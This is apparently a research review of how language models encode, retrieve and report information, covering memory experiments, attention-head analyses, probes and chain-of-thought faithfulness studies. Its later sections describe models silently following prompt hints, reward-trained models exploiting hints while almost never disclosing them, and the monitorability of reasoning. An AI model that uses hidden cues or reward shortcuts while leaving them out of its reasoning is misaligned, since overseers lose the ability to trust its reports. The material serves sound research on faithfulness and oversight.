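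Reasoning before answering helped with both direct and reversed questions, and helped more with the reversed ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, so the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the share of facts they encoded but couldn't recall fell from 26–34% to 11–12%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning let them recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it.

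Calderon and colleagues considered three ways reasoning might help a model answer correctly. It might make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. It might let the model work the answer out from other facts. Or the text the model writes while reasoning might cue the fact it has stored. The first can't be the main cause, because these models became more consistent when they reasoned. However, prompting did make correct answers less consistent in the smaller Gemma 3 models, which had no special training for reasoning.

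They favour the last explanation, partly because reasoning recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that the models had *not* encoded. That figure is a useful baseline for guessing and inference, but an imperfect one, because a model that lacks a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts it would need to work it out. For reversed questions, a model may benefit from writing out its reasoning in the same way as it benefits from the list of options. If it writes down a few Scottish bands from the 1980s, it can check each candidate in the direction it learned.

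A different prompt might also elicit the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced in 1,000 attempts, all of which began from the same bare question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only by looking inside a model, and these unproduced answers would be a good place to test that.

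## Word lists and long documents in the prompt

Unlike training text, text in a prompt stays available while the model answers, as in an open-book exam. Correct answers are therefore harder to interpret, because the model can produce them more easily. For example, a model that quotes a contract's nineteen-day notice period may have registered the period while reading the contract, or it may have retrieved the words only after being asked.

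### What the model computes before and after the question

Suppose the contract comes first in the prompt and the question about June comes last. Attention is divided into many units called *heads*. At every token of the contract, each head produces a *key* vector, which works like a label, and a *value* vector, which holds what later positions can copy. Because attention only moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, the question can't affect the keys and values at clause 14, which would be the same if the user had asked about delivery charges.

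At each token of the question, the head produces a third vector, the *query*, and compares it with the stored keys. The closer the match, the more weight the corresponding value receives. The head's output at position t is the weighted average

o(t) = a(t,1)·v(1) + a(t,2)·v(2) + … + a(t,t)·v(t),

where v(i) is the value at position i and the weights a(t,i) add up to 1. If the query at "cancel" closely matches the key at "nineteen", most of the weight goes to that position, and the head adds information from it to the residual stream.

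The value at "nineteen" may contain little more than the word itself. When the model read clause 14, it may not have worked out that the buyer could leave at short notice. It could have done that after the question arrived. So a correct answer doesn't show when the model worked this out, even if changing clause 14 changes the answer.

One way to separate reading from retrieval is to put the question before the contract, so that the model processes clause 14 with the question about cancellation already in its context. If the answers improve a lot, the model had not put the information into the form the question needed when it read the contract first. Another way is to leave the question after the contract and probe the model's internal activity at clause 14. Anything the probe finds there was computed before the model reached the question.

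The third way is to remove the text before the test, as in a human memory experiment. Researchers could block attention from the question to the contract but let the question attend to a paragraph of unrelated text between them. Correct answers would then depend on what the model had carried forward into that paragraph. Researchers can also train the model on the text and test it without the text in the prompt. Deleting the text from the prompt without such training would leave nothing of it to test, because the weights wouldn't have changed.

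### The Tulving test

In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave the small model Mistral 7B an experiment that Tulving had designed for people. The model received a list of 48 common words and then 32 cues. Eight cues were copies of list words, eight were associated with list words, eight rhymed with them, and eight were unrelated. In the recognition task, the model had to say whether each cue was on the list. In the recall task, it had to name a list word that the cue brought to mind, or answer "none".

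In the immediate version, every prompt contained both the list and a cue. In the delayed version, the list came in the first message of a chat and the cues followed in later messages. The table gives the proportions for Mistral, with Tulving's human results in brackets.

| Cue | Called "on the list", immediate | Called "on the list", delayed | Led to a list word, immediate | Led to a list word, delayed |
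|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1.00 (0.78) | 0.46 (0.71) | 0.46 (0.69) | 0 (0.60) |
| Associate | 0 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.20) | 0.49 (0.54) | 0.40 (0.37) |
| Rhyme | 0 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.01 (0.31) |
| Unrelated | 0 (0.08) | 0.41 (0.18) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0 (0.02) |

Immediate recognition was perfect. This is unsurprising because the task only requires checking whether the cue word appears earlier in the prompt, and attention is well suited to matching a word with an earlier copy.

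The wording of the recall task probably explains the gap between recognition and recall for copied words better than a failure of memory does. The model recognised every copied word but named a list word for fewer than half of them, although repeating the cue would have counted as correct. The recall prompt asked for an associated word, and Chauvet found that in the delayed version the model mostly answered copies with sensible associates, whether or not they were on the list, as it would in a word-association game.

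The same habit makes it hard to attribute the 0.40 for delayed recall from associates to memory. The model itself generated some of the associates when asked for a word strongly associated with each list word, and the rest were synonyms and antonyms. Given such an associate, a model might well produce the list word without ever having received the list. Presenting the associates without a list would show how often that happens.

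In delayed recognition, the hit rate and the average false-alarm rate across the three kinds of foil were both 0.46, so d-prime was zero. The human averages give a d-prime of about 1.5. It would be odd for a model to lose a 48-word list after a few chat messages, since chat software normally sends the model the whole conversation each time.

Another test asked for words by their place in the list ("What is the first word in the list?"). Mistral answered 23% of these questions correctly in the immediate version and none in the delayed version. In one delayed run, it answered every question with a fruit. Chauvet considers two explanations, context length and the model's tendency to make things up. But we would also expect such answers if the software had failed to pass the list to the model. The delayed scores are poor evidence of forgetting without a record of the exact input, which would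 show whether the list was included.

### Studied facts and recombined foils

A harder recognition test uses foils made entirely of words from the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 lists of facts of the form "The person is in the location". If the list puts the lawyer in the park and the doctor in the bank, "Is the lawyer in the bank?" is a foil. To reject it, the model has to retrieve which person is in which place, because "lawyer" and "bank" both appear in the list.

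They also varied the *fan*, the number of studied facts in which each item appears. In their largest experiment, invented names for objects and locations had fans of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20. Each of five runs had 980 studied pairs and 980 foils. The researchers scored the evidence for each test item q as

a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)],

where the probabilities are those the model gave to the two answers. A score above zero counted as "old".

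As the fan increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4.1's hit rate for studied pairs stayed almost constant, going from 97.0% to 98.8%. Its false alarm rate for foils, which were new combinations of familiar names, rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. The average score of the foils rose from about −4.7 to 0, and that of the studied pairs from about 6.6 to 8.3.

The false-alarm rate overstates how much information was missing, because the cut-off stayed at zero while the scores shifted. At a fan of 20, the middle half of the foil scores spanned about 8.8 units and the middle half of the studied-pair scores about 2.2. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 5 would keep about 98% of the hits and reduce false alarms to roughly 22%. This rough calculation suggests that the model's probabilities separated old from new much better than its yes-or-no answers did.

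ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human memory, predicts a different pattern. In it, the strength of the link between a cue and a fact falls by the natural logarithm of the fan. If the two cues in a question share a total weight of 1, raising the fan from 1 to 20 lowers a studied fact's activation by ln 20, or about 3. But in GPT-4.1, the evidence for studied facts rose by about 1.7. Cao and colleagues think *global-matching* models fit the results better. In these models, a test item's familiarity is the sum of its similarity to everything on the list, so a foil gains familiarity each time one of its parts appears in another fact.

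At a fan of 20, twenty objects and twenty locations make only 400 possible pairs, and the design requires studying all of them, so no new pairs are left to use as foils. The researchers must have made those foils some other way, which could have affected the false-alarm rate. The overall trend doesn't depend on that level, since false alarms began to rise at a fan of 3.

False alarms also rose as the test went on, from 12.7% in the first stretch of questions to 64.9% in the last, while hits rose slightly from 95.5% to 99.0%. All the questions were in one growing prompt, which by the end contained the study list and well over a thousand earlier questions. About half of those questions paired familiar names in combinations that were not on the list. Testing each question in a fresh prompt would show whether the earlier questions were responsible.

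### Priming scored by another model

People who can't recall a word may still complete a fragment of it more quickly if they saw it recently. Psychologists call this *priming*, and use it to look for effects of exposure without asking people what they remember. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to build a priming test for language models. Each of the 100 items had two versions of the prompt, one with an evocative passage on a theme such as the deep sea, and a control with a dry passage on something like shipping-container standards. Both versions continued with the same short technical exchange and then the same creative task, such as proposing codenames for a data-compression library.

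This design is good for testing whether a model uses a passage, because only the first passage differs between the versions. If the codenames relate more to the sea after the sea passage, the passage influenced them. Scoring that influence is harder. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared the two outputs and scored how strongly the theme showed. All 17 tested models scored between 42 and 52.

Nobody can tell how large an effect those scores represent without knowing how GPT-4o-mini would score two outputs from the *same* control prompt. A judge looking for a theme may find some of it by chance, and a narrow range of scores could reflect the judge's tendency to give similar scores as much as a similarity between models. The human comparison doesn't help, because Qin and colleagues report that five participants scored 100% on every part of the benchmark, yet the priming scale stops at 95, and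 it is unclear what a perfect score for being influenced would mean.

As a check, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rescored everything, and the overall ranking hardly changed. But the ranking could stay the same even if the two judges disagreed completely about priming, because priming makes up only a third of the overall score. The models' priming scores differed by at most about 9 points, which can shift an overall score by about 3, while scores on each of the other two parts differed by 30 points or more.

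A forced choice would be easier to interpret. The judge would see one set of codenames and four themes, and pick the theme that had appeared in the prompt. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. To show that priming happened without reportable knowledge, researchers would also have to ask the models about the passage. Most models could probably have described it, because the passage was still in the prompt.

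### Remembering which passage came first

Questions about order are useful because the answer usually isn't written in the text. *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Sequence Order Recall Task, in which a model sees two short passages from a book and has to say which came first. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The researchers used nine books that had recently come out of copyright, and varied how the models got access to them.

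| Access to the book | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49–57% |
| Training on the book, with no text in the prompt | No clear improvement (two models) |
| Excerpt of up to 2,500 words in the prompt | 56–95%, mostly above 77% |
| Excerpt of 10,000 or 20,000 words in the prompt | 56–79% (three models) |
| Two passages found by a search program | 55–67% |

The search program listed the passages by how similar they were to the question, so the list no longer showed their order in the book. When the program found the right passages and they appeared in book order, the small model Llama 3 8B scored around 90%. Most of the answer was available from the prompt during the test.

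Without the text in the prompt, two models trained on the books could not put the passages in order, even though the training text contained the same sequence. This may be because each training update adjusts the weights to predict the next word, which does not require a record of which chapter came earlier. The models might also have learned very little of the books. A recall test on the same passages would help distinguish these explanations.

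People could do the task from memory. Pink and colleagues tested 155 readers of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* an average of about a week after they finished it. Readers were right 64% of the time for 50-word passages, and 76% of the time when the passages were more than 25,000 words apart.

The wording of the question also affects these scores. Pink and colleagues tried 12 prompts on a separate set of questions and kept the best one for each model, so the accuracies are closer to a best case than to what an ordinary user would get. Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions scored at chance, perhaps more because they didn't understand the task than because they couldn't access the text.

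A model's bias toward one answer label can hide what it has encoded. Suppose a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.9 when A is correct and 0.7 when B is correct. It will always answer "A" and score 50%. But if the researcher asks every question twice, with the labels swapped, the correct passage gets an average probability of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, which is enough to identify it. A later study by the same group used this method, so its accuracies aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

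### What one attention head retrieves

That later study, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026), put the whole of *Roger Ackroyd* into the prompt of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Like people, the models did better when the passages were further apart, and they reached at least 70% for the most distant ones. The smaller model's accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of human readers at any distance, although the readers, unlike the model, had to answer without the text.

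A model might work out the order from the plot, since a murder normally comes before its solution. To test this, the researchers cut the novel into blocks of four sentences and shuffled them. Accuracy hardly changed. The shuffled versions were also unlikely to have been in the training data, so memory of the published novel can't explain the result.

They then looked for information about position in the value vectors at the original passages, which the models compute before the question arrives. In some heads, they found a direction along which the vectors' projections tended to rise or fall steadily through the text. To make sure the direction didn't depend on a particular story, they derived it from a list of 60,000 random nouns and tested it on shuffled versions of the novel and a transcript from the House of Commons.

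The question quotes the two passages again. When each model reached a quoted passage, one head in particular directed much of its attention to the original passage (64% on average in the smaller model and 39% in the larger one) and retrieved its position signal. The head seems to look up where the passage occurred so that later layers can compare the two passages' positions.

To test whether the models used the signal, Pink and colleagues removed it from the output of that one head. If w is the direction that carries the position, scaled to length 1, and o is the head's output, they replaced o with

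o − (o · w)w.

They did this only at the two passages quoted in the question and left the processing of the novel unchanged. Accuracy fell by 10–15%, to near chance on average. Making the signal 1.75 times as strong raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. Random directions served as a control.

This separates reading from retrieval better than any of the list experiments. The models encoded a passage's position while reading, before any question about it appeared, and retrieved that information at test time. However, the signal they encoded in advance was very simple, marking a passage as about two-thirds of the way through, for example, without indicating its content. It would also be hard to prove that the same head matters in other tasks, although the researchers found that it affected a version with four passages and that two other small models had similar heads.

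### Needles in long documents

A model that continues a long report sensibly may not have used most of it. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a document three small models needed to predict the next word. They chose cases where a model confidently predicted the right token from the full text. Then they showed the model only the last 32 tokens and added earlier ones until it gave the right token a probability at least 0.2 higher than its second choice. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in documents of about 7,000 tokens.

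Selecting confident predictions probably favoured easy ones, so the true share may be lower. Vakilian and colleagues also found that the models often needed much more text to keep the whole set of probabilities close to the original than to keep the same top choice. Earlier text may therefore influence a prediction without changing the most likely word. Still, a good continuation is weak evidence that a model used a particular clause thirty pages back.

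A *needle-in-a-haystack* test deals with this by placing one distinctive fact in a long document and asking for it. If the fact can't be guessed, a correct answer shows that the model retrieved it, but not that it used the rest of the document. The test is easier when the question repeats words from the planted sentence, because attention can match them directly. Asking whether the buyer can "walk away" would be a stricter test of clause 14 than asking about "notice".

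In 2023, *Lost in the Middle*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models did worse when the relevant item was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near the beginning or end. The effect is named after the paper. The models tested are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. But the paper's tasks led to an influential attempt to find out whether the models had really lost the information they failed to report.

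### "Know but Don't Tell"

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on two of Liu's tasks. In one, the prompt listed 100 pairs of long random codes, and the model had to return the second code of a pair when given the first. In the other, the model had to answer a question using 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

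For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to predict which of 11 positions, from the beginning of the list to the end, held the relevant pair or document. With the code pairs, at least one layer always gave almost perfect accuracy, and accuracy became perfect by layer 13. Pairs in the middle took more layers to locate. Accuracy was lower with documents, and for a document in the middle it fell in the layers after its peak.

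In both tasks, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position tested. The probe was almost never wrong about the code pairs, so nearly all the model's wrong answers in that task must have come from prompts where the probe could decode the position. Lu and colleagues concluded that the models "know but don't tell".

The probe recovers much less information than that phrase suggests. Telling 11 positions apart takes about 3.5 bits of information, whereas each code contained 128 bits. A model could locate the right pair every time and still copy the code wrongly. If it copied each of the 32 characters correctly 99% of the time, it would get the whole code right only 72% of the time (0.99³²). Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode where a document is without being able to use its content in an answer.

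The same problem is worse for documents. A signal that points to document 16 doesn't show that the model has understood it, or even that it has retrieved the sentence with the answer. In the contract example, finding that the model's internal activity points to page 23 would be encouraging, but it wouldn't answer the buyer's question about June.

The probe reads the last token, which comes after the question, so it could be detecting the result of a search that the question triggered. With random codes, it almost certainly is, because nothing marks one pair as relevant before the question. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what the models worked out while reading the list.

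The comparison also favours the probe because, as in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, only the probe learned from labelled examples. Here the probe chose from just 11 options, and the researchers reported its accuracy at the best layer, while the model had to write out an answer. The two tests would be more alike if the model were asked for the position of the pair, with the same 11 options, or if the probe were trained to decode the first character of the code.

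Another of their results suggests that some models may find the information too late. With 35 to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where decoding peaked in a later layer. When the location becomes available in a late layer, fewer layers remain to fetch the content and turn it into an answer. This is a correlation, though, and a document that is hard to find could cause both the late peak and the wrong answers. Patching would be a better test. Researchers could take the vector from a prompt where the right pair is tenth, put it into one where the right pair is fiftieth, and see whether the model now copies the tenth code.

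### Noticing that text is missing

Attention finds a clause in the prompt by matching its keys, so it can't find a clause that has been deleted. Suppose someone removes clause 14, which sets the notice period, before giving the contract to the model. If asked about the notice period, the model might still answer "thirty days" because contracts usually give that long. It can detect the omission only from the remaining text, such as numbering that jumps from 13 to 15 or a later reference to "the period in clause 14".

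If the prompt contains both the original and the edited contract, the model has to check each original clause against the edited version and find one with no counterpart. The recombined foils posed a similar problem, since to reject one the model had to establish that two names did not appear together anywhere on the list. GPT-4.1 had much more trouble rejecting these foils than confirming pairs that were on the list. It may have had difficulty establishing absence, although its cut-off also biased it towards answering "old".

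A fair test of whether a model detects missing text needs to include intact documents. Otherwise, a model could appear to succeed by always reporting a gap, or by naming clause 14 because contracts often have problems there. The researcher should delete different clauses in different trials, renumber the remaining clauses in some of them, and compare how often the model reports a gap in the altered contracts with how often it reports one in complete contracts. Renumbering would show whether the model had compared the content of the two versions or had only noticed that clause 15 came after clause 13.

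## Hints and warnings that models leave out of their answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. To test whether this text reports what the model is using, researchers put something in the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### The paired-prompt test

The researcher first asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, and the model picks, for example, C. The researcher then asks it again with a hint, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model now picks B, the hint probably changed its answer. The researcher or another model then checks whether the model mentioned the professor in its reasoning.

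Suppose the researcher does this with 100 questions. The model switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 cases. The model therefore disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where it apparently used it.

Some of the 40 answers would have switched anyway, because sampled answers to the same question can differ. To estimate how many, the researcher asks the 100 questions a second time without the hint, and counts the answers that move to the option the hint would have named. If eight do, the hint accounts for only about 32 of the 40 switches. If none of the eight chance switches came with a mention of the hint, disclosure among real uses is

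10 / (40 − 8) ≈ 31%.

The number of unmentioned uses then falls from 30 to 22. But if the model mentioned the hint just as often when it switched by chance, the disclosure rate stays at 25%.

Adding any sentence, whatever its content, might also change a close decision. A stricter control would add a sentence of similar length that doesn't favour any option.

This correction gives a total, but it can't identify which eight switches were due to chance. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) comes closer to showing whether the hint affected each answer by comparing the model's answer probabilities with and without the hint. This comparison can also detect a hint that made B more likely even though the model didn't choose it.

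### Six kinds of hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These changed the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' written explanations never mentioned the biasing features.

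In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU (many academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%, according to Young. The reasoning that left hints out was longer than the reasoning that mentioned them, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

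Chen and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. This made models disclose hints modestly more often at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint, in more explicit wording, to 12 models with publicly available weights. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young ran each prompt once and didn't measure how many answers would have switched by chance, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches where the reasoning didn't acknowledge it.

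DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests that the more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment could explain the difference. A second way of scoring the same responses shows that the choice of judge matters. This method counted any response containing certain keywords as a disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

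| Hint | What the prompt contains | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag containing the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The answer that an automatic marking system expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
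| Unethical information | An answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint was to list the target option first. It changed few answers and added no words that the reasoning could mention, so the table omits it.

The expert's opinion had the highest disclosure rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. The keyword search looks for any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model might write that the professor favours B, then argue for B as if it had worked the answer out independently. It would have mentioned the hint without saying that it used it. Someone monitoring the model would still learn that the hint was there, so the right scoring method depends on what the monitor needs to know.

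Young also ran a rougher keyword search on the reasoning and the user-visible final answers separately. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and short answers that give only the chosen option would produce the same gap.

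### Does the reasoning have to mention the hint?

Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an omitted hint is not always a sign of unfaithfulness. A transformer's computation is spread across many layers and attention heads, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of it out. The written reasoning may therefore omit a hint without being false.

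They tested this by sampling 128 responses to each question and keeping the ones that switched to the hinted option. They then estimated the chance that at least one of k such responses would mention the hint. If c of the n responses mention it, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With a hint from a professor, the small model Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Two small Llama models stayed below 0.5, and increasing k made little difference with metadata or with black squares marking the hinted option.

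Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, but the figure rises with k for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. At 0.1% per response, the chance is under 2%, and the curve would look flat. The curves could therefore differ because the hint is mentioned at different rates, even if the reason for leaving it out is the same.

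The result for Gemma still shows something about what the model can report. The figure is an average over questions, so the model must have been able to mention the professor on most of those tested. But a user who sees only one response will usually see one that leaves the professor out.

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence from an experiment that separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint. Let c be the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the reasoning it wrote with it. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then

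direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint from the prompt but keep the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was there. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.1 with the original question and the reasoning the model wrote without the hint. If replacing only that reasoning with the reasoning written with the hint raises the probability to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4.

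With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. The professor's opinion may have led the models to produce arguments for B, which then made B more likely. But part of the effect could come simply from reasoning that ends by choosing B, which will favour B whatever argument comes before it.

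These results undermine the claim that reasoning which omits a hint must be a justification added afterwards. But that reasoning still isn't a good report of what the model used, because the reader doesn't learn about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of the relevant responses from the small models didn't mention the hint, but their judge was inaccurate. Only 36% of the responses it classified as mentioning the hint did so, and it detected only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated two of their other faithfulness tests using only responses without any hint-related words, and the findings held.

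### Hints that take work to follow

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can't silently follow a hint too complex for it to work out without writing. They tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The simple hint put the answer in a metadata tag. The complex hints gave a calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, counting A as 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means option C.

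Dhoot and colleagues measured unmentioned use by taking how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it and subtracting how often it chose the same option without a hint. The same correction reduced 30 unmentioned switches to 22 in the example above. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. It was still 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, but that model had received a different kind of puzzle.

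Unmentioned use of hints can fall even if disclosure doesn't rise. If a model follows 40% of simple hints and 10% of complex ones, and leaves out three quarters of the hints it follows of each kind, unmentioned use falls from 30% to 7.5%. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether models failed to work out the complex hints or were less inclined to follow them. Claude Opus 4.8 is a clearer case because it still followed complex hints often, and its reasoning almost always showed that it was using them.

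When models followed a hint, almost all of them left it out less often if it was complex than if it was simple. These comparisons involve few cases, and the judge applied different standards to the two kinds of hint. It checked for a reference to the supplied answer when the hint was simple, and for a written-out calculation when it was complex. A model could write out the calculation without saying why it was doing it.

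A second experiment suggests that needing to write out their reasoning isn't the main reason models disclose hints. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately models worked out the hints when they could reason in writing and when they had to answer immediately. Some did nearly as well without writing. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy, for example, fell by at most 12 percentage points on hints that required multiplying large numbers. Yet even when models could have worked out the hint silently, they followed it without mentioning it no more than 30% of the time. They may have learned in training to show this kind of work, in which case different training could remove the habit.

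### Dangerous findings outside the task

In the hint experiments, the changed answer is evidence that the model used the hint. When a model leaves out a warning, there may be no such evidence, because its answer might have been the same without the dangerous information.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, used 64 invented radiology cases to study omitted warnings. Each case described a lung nodule (a small growth that may or may not be cancer) and a life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air building up under pressure) or free air below the diaphragm. Four models received each case once with each of three instructions. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the strict one asked the model to report only the nodule, and the open one asked for all clinically significant findings.

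With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o left it out in 92% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 91%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 52% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47%. With the strict instruction, all four left it out every time.

Shin then tested three larger models on 24 of the cases. GPT-5 always left out the dangerous finding under both narrow instructions, although only nine pairs of responses were usable for the focused instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83–96% of cases, describing it in one response as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

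The scoring may account for some of the omissions under the focused instruction. The two judge models read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they could have missed a warning at the end. When Shin collected new responses three weeks later and had the judges read them in full, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still reported the finding only 19–20% of the time, up from 8–9%. Most of the responses that omitted it completed the nodule work-up correctly.

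The open instruction controls for inability by showing that the same model can pick out the dangerous finding from the same text and report it. This control is demanding because the instruction doesn't name the finding, whereas a direct question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" would give the model a cue.

However, the control comes from a separate run, so it can't show what the model encoded while writing about the nodule. The instruction could change how the model encoded the finding only if it came before the case, as with a contract that comes before the question.

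Shin compares these omissions with *inattentional blindness*, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are concentrating on a task. In one experiment, roughly half the people counting basketball passes missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. In another, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added, although many had looked straight at the gorilla.

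A narrow task reduces what both people and models report, so their behaviour is similar. Shin argues that following instructions is not a rival explanation, since people also miss the gorilla because of their task. But being told to count passes doesn't forbid anyone from mentioning a gorilla, whereas the strict instruction does forbid the model from mentioning other findings, so its silence may be obedience. The focused instruction is less explicit, but a model could still take it as a limit on what to include in the answer.

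Someone who didn't notice the gorilla couldn't report it if asked a moment later, but a model could, because the text is still in its prompt. A correct report would therefore be weak evidence of what the model processed on the first pass. Shin agrees that transformers don't have the limited attention that explains the human effect, and claims only that the behaviour is similar.

An image experiment by Shin comes closer to the human studies because its narrow task didn't forbid mentioning other things. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw, "including anything unexpected or artificial". While counting ribs, GPT-4o never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When describing everything, the four models mentioned the star 79–96% of the time.

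The open instruction also encouraged false alarms in some models. GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of images that didn't contain one. But d-primes ranged from 1.38 to 2.32 across the four models, so all four could detect the added objects.

Shin also asked the radiology models between one and three specific questions about the nodule. With one question, almost every response left out the dangerous finding. With three, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported it in 88% of cases, while the OpenAI models still never did. The average response grew from 189 characters with one question to 1,046 with three. Haiku left out the warning less often when it had more questions to answer about the nodule, which is the opposite of what we would expect if limited attention caused the omissions. The longer answers may have left more room for the warning.

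### Four explanations of silence

A model may leave a hint or warning out of its answer because it didn't encode the information, or encoded it but didn't use it. It may also have used the information but been unable to report doing so, or been able to report it but treated it as irrelevant or withheld it.

| Explanation | Control that tells it from the next |
|---|---|
| Not encoded | Probe the model's activity during the silent run. A reliable probe that recovers the information shows that the model encoded it. |
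| Encoded but not used | Change the information in the prompt or inside the model. If the output changes more often than chance would explain, the model used it. |
| Used but not reportable | Ask the model directly and allow it to disclose. If it can tell cases where the information changed its answer from cases where it didn't, the use is reportable. |
| Reportable but judged irrelevant or withheld | To separate these two, tell the model that the information is relevant. If it still says nothing until the researcher removes a reason for secrecy, it was withholding the information. |

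Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, applied the first of these controls to three models with four to eight billion weights. They kept only responses that didn't mention the hint and trained probes to identify the hinted option from the residual stream at the end of the reasoning. Accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma and lower for Llama. Guessing would be right 20–25% of the time.

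The probes also worked when the model's answer didn't follow the hint. In those cases, the model encoded the hint without visibly using it, although the hint may still have raised the probability of the hinted option. A probe at the wrong point in the reasoning could miss the hint. In one test on Qwen, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle and 95% at the end, perhaps because the model attended to the hint again as it approached its answer.

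To test whether the model used the pneumothorax in the radiology cases, one could replace it with a harmless finding and compare the nodule work-ups. If the recommended follow-up changed, the model had used the pneumothorax even though it didn't report it. If the work-up stayed the same, the model might have encoded the pneumothorax without it affecting the answer. Shin's three instructions can't distinguish these possibilities because they change the task but not the medical facts.

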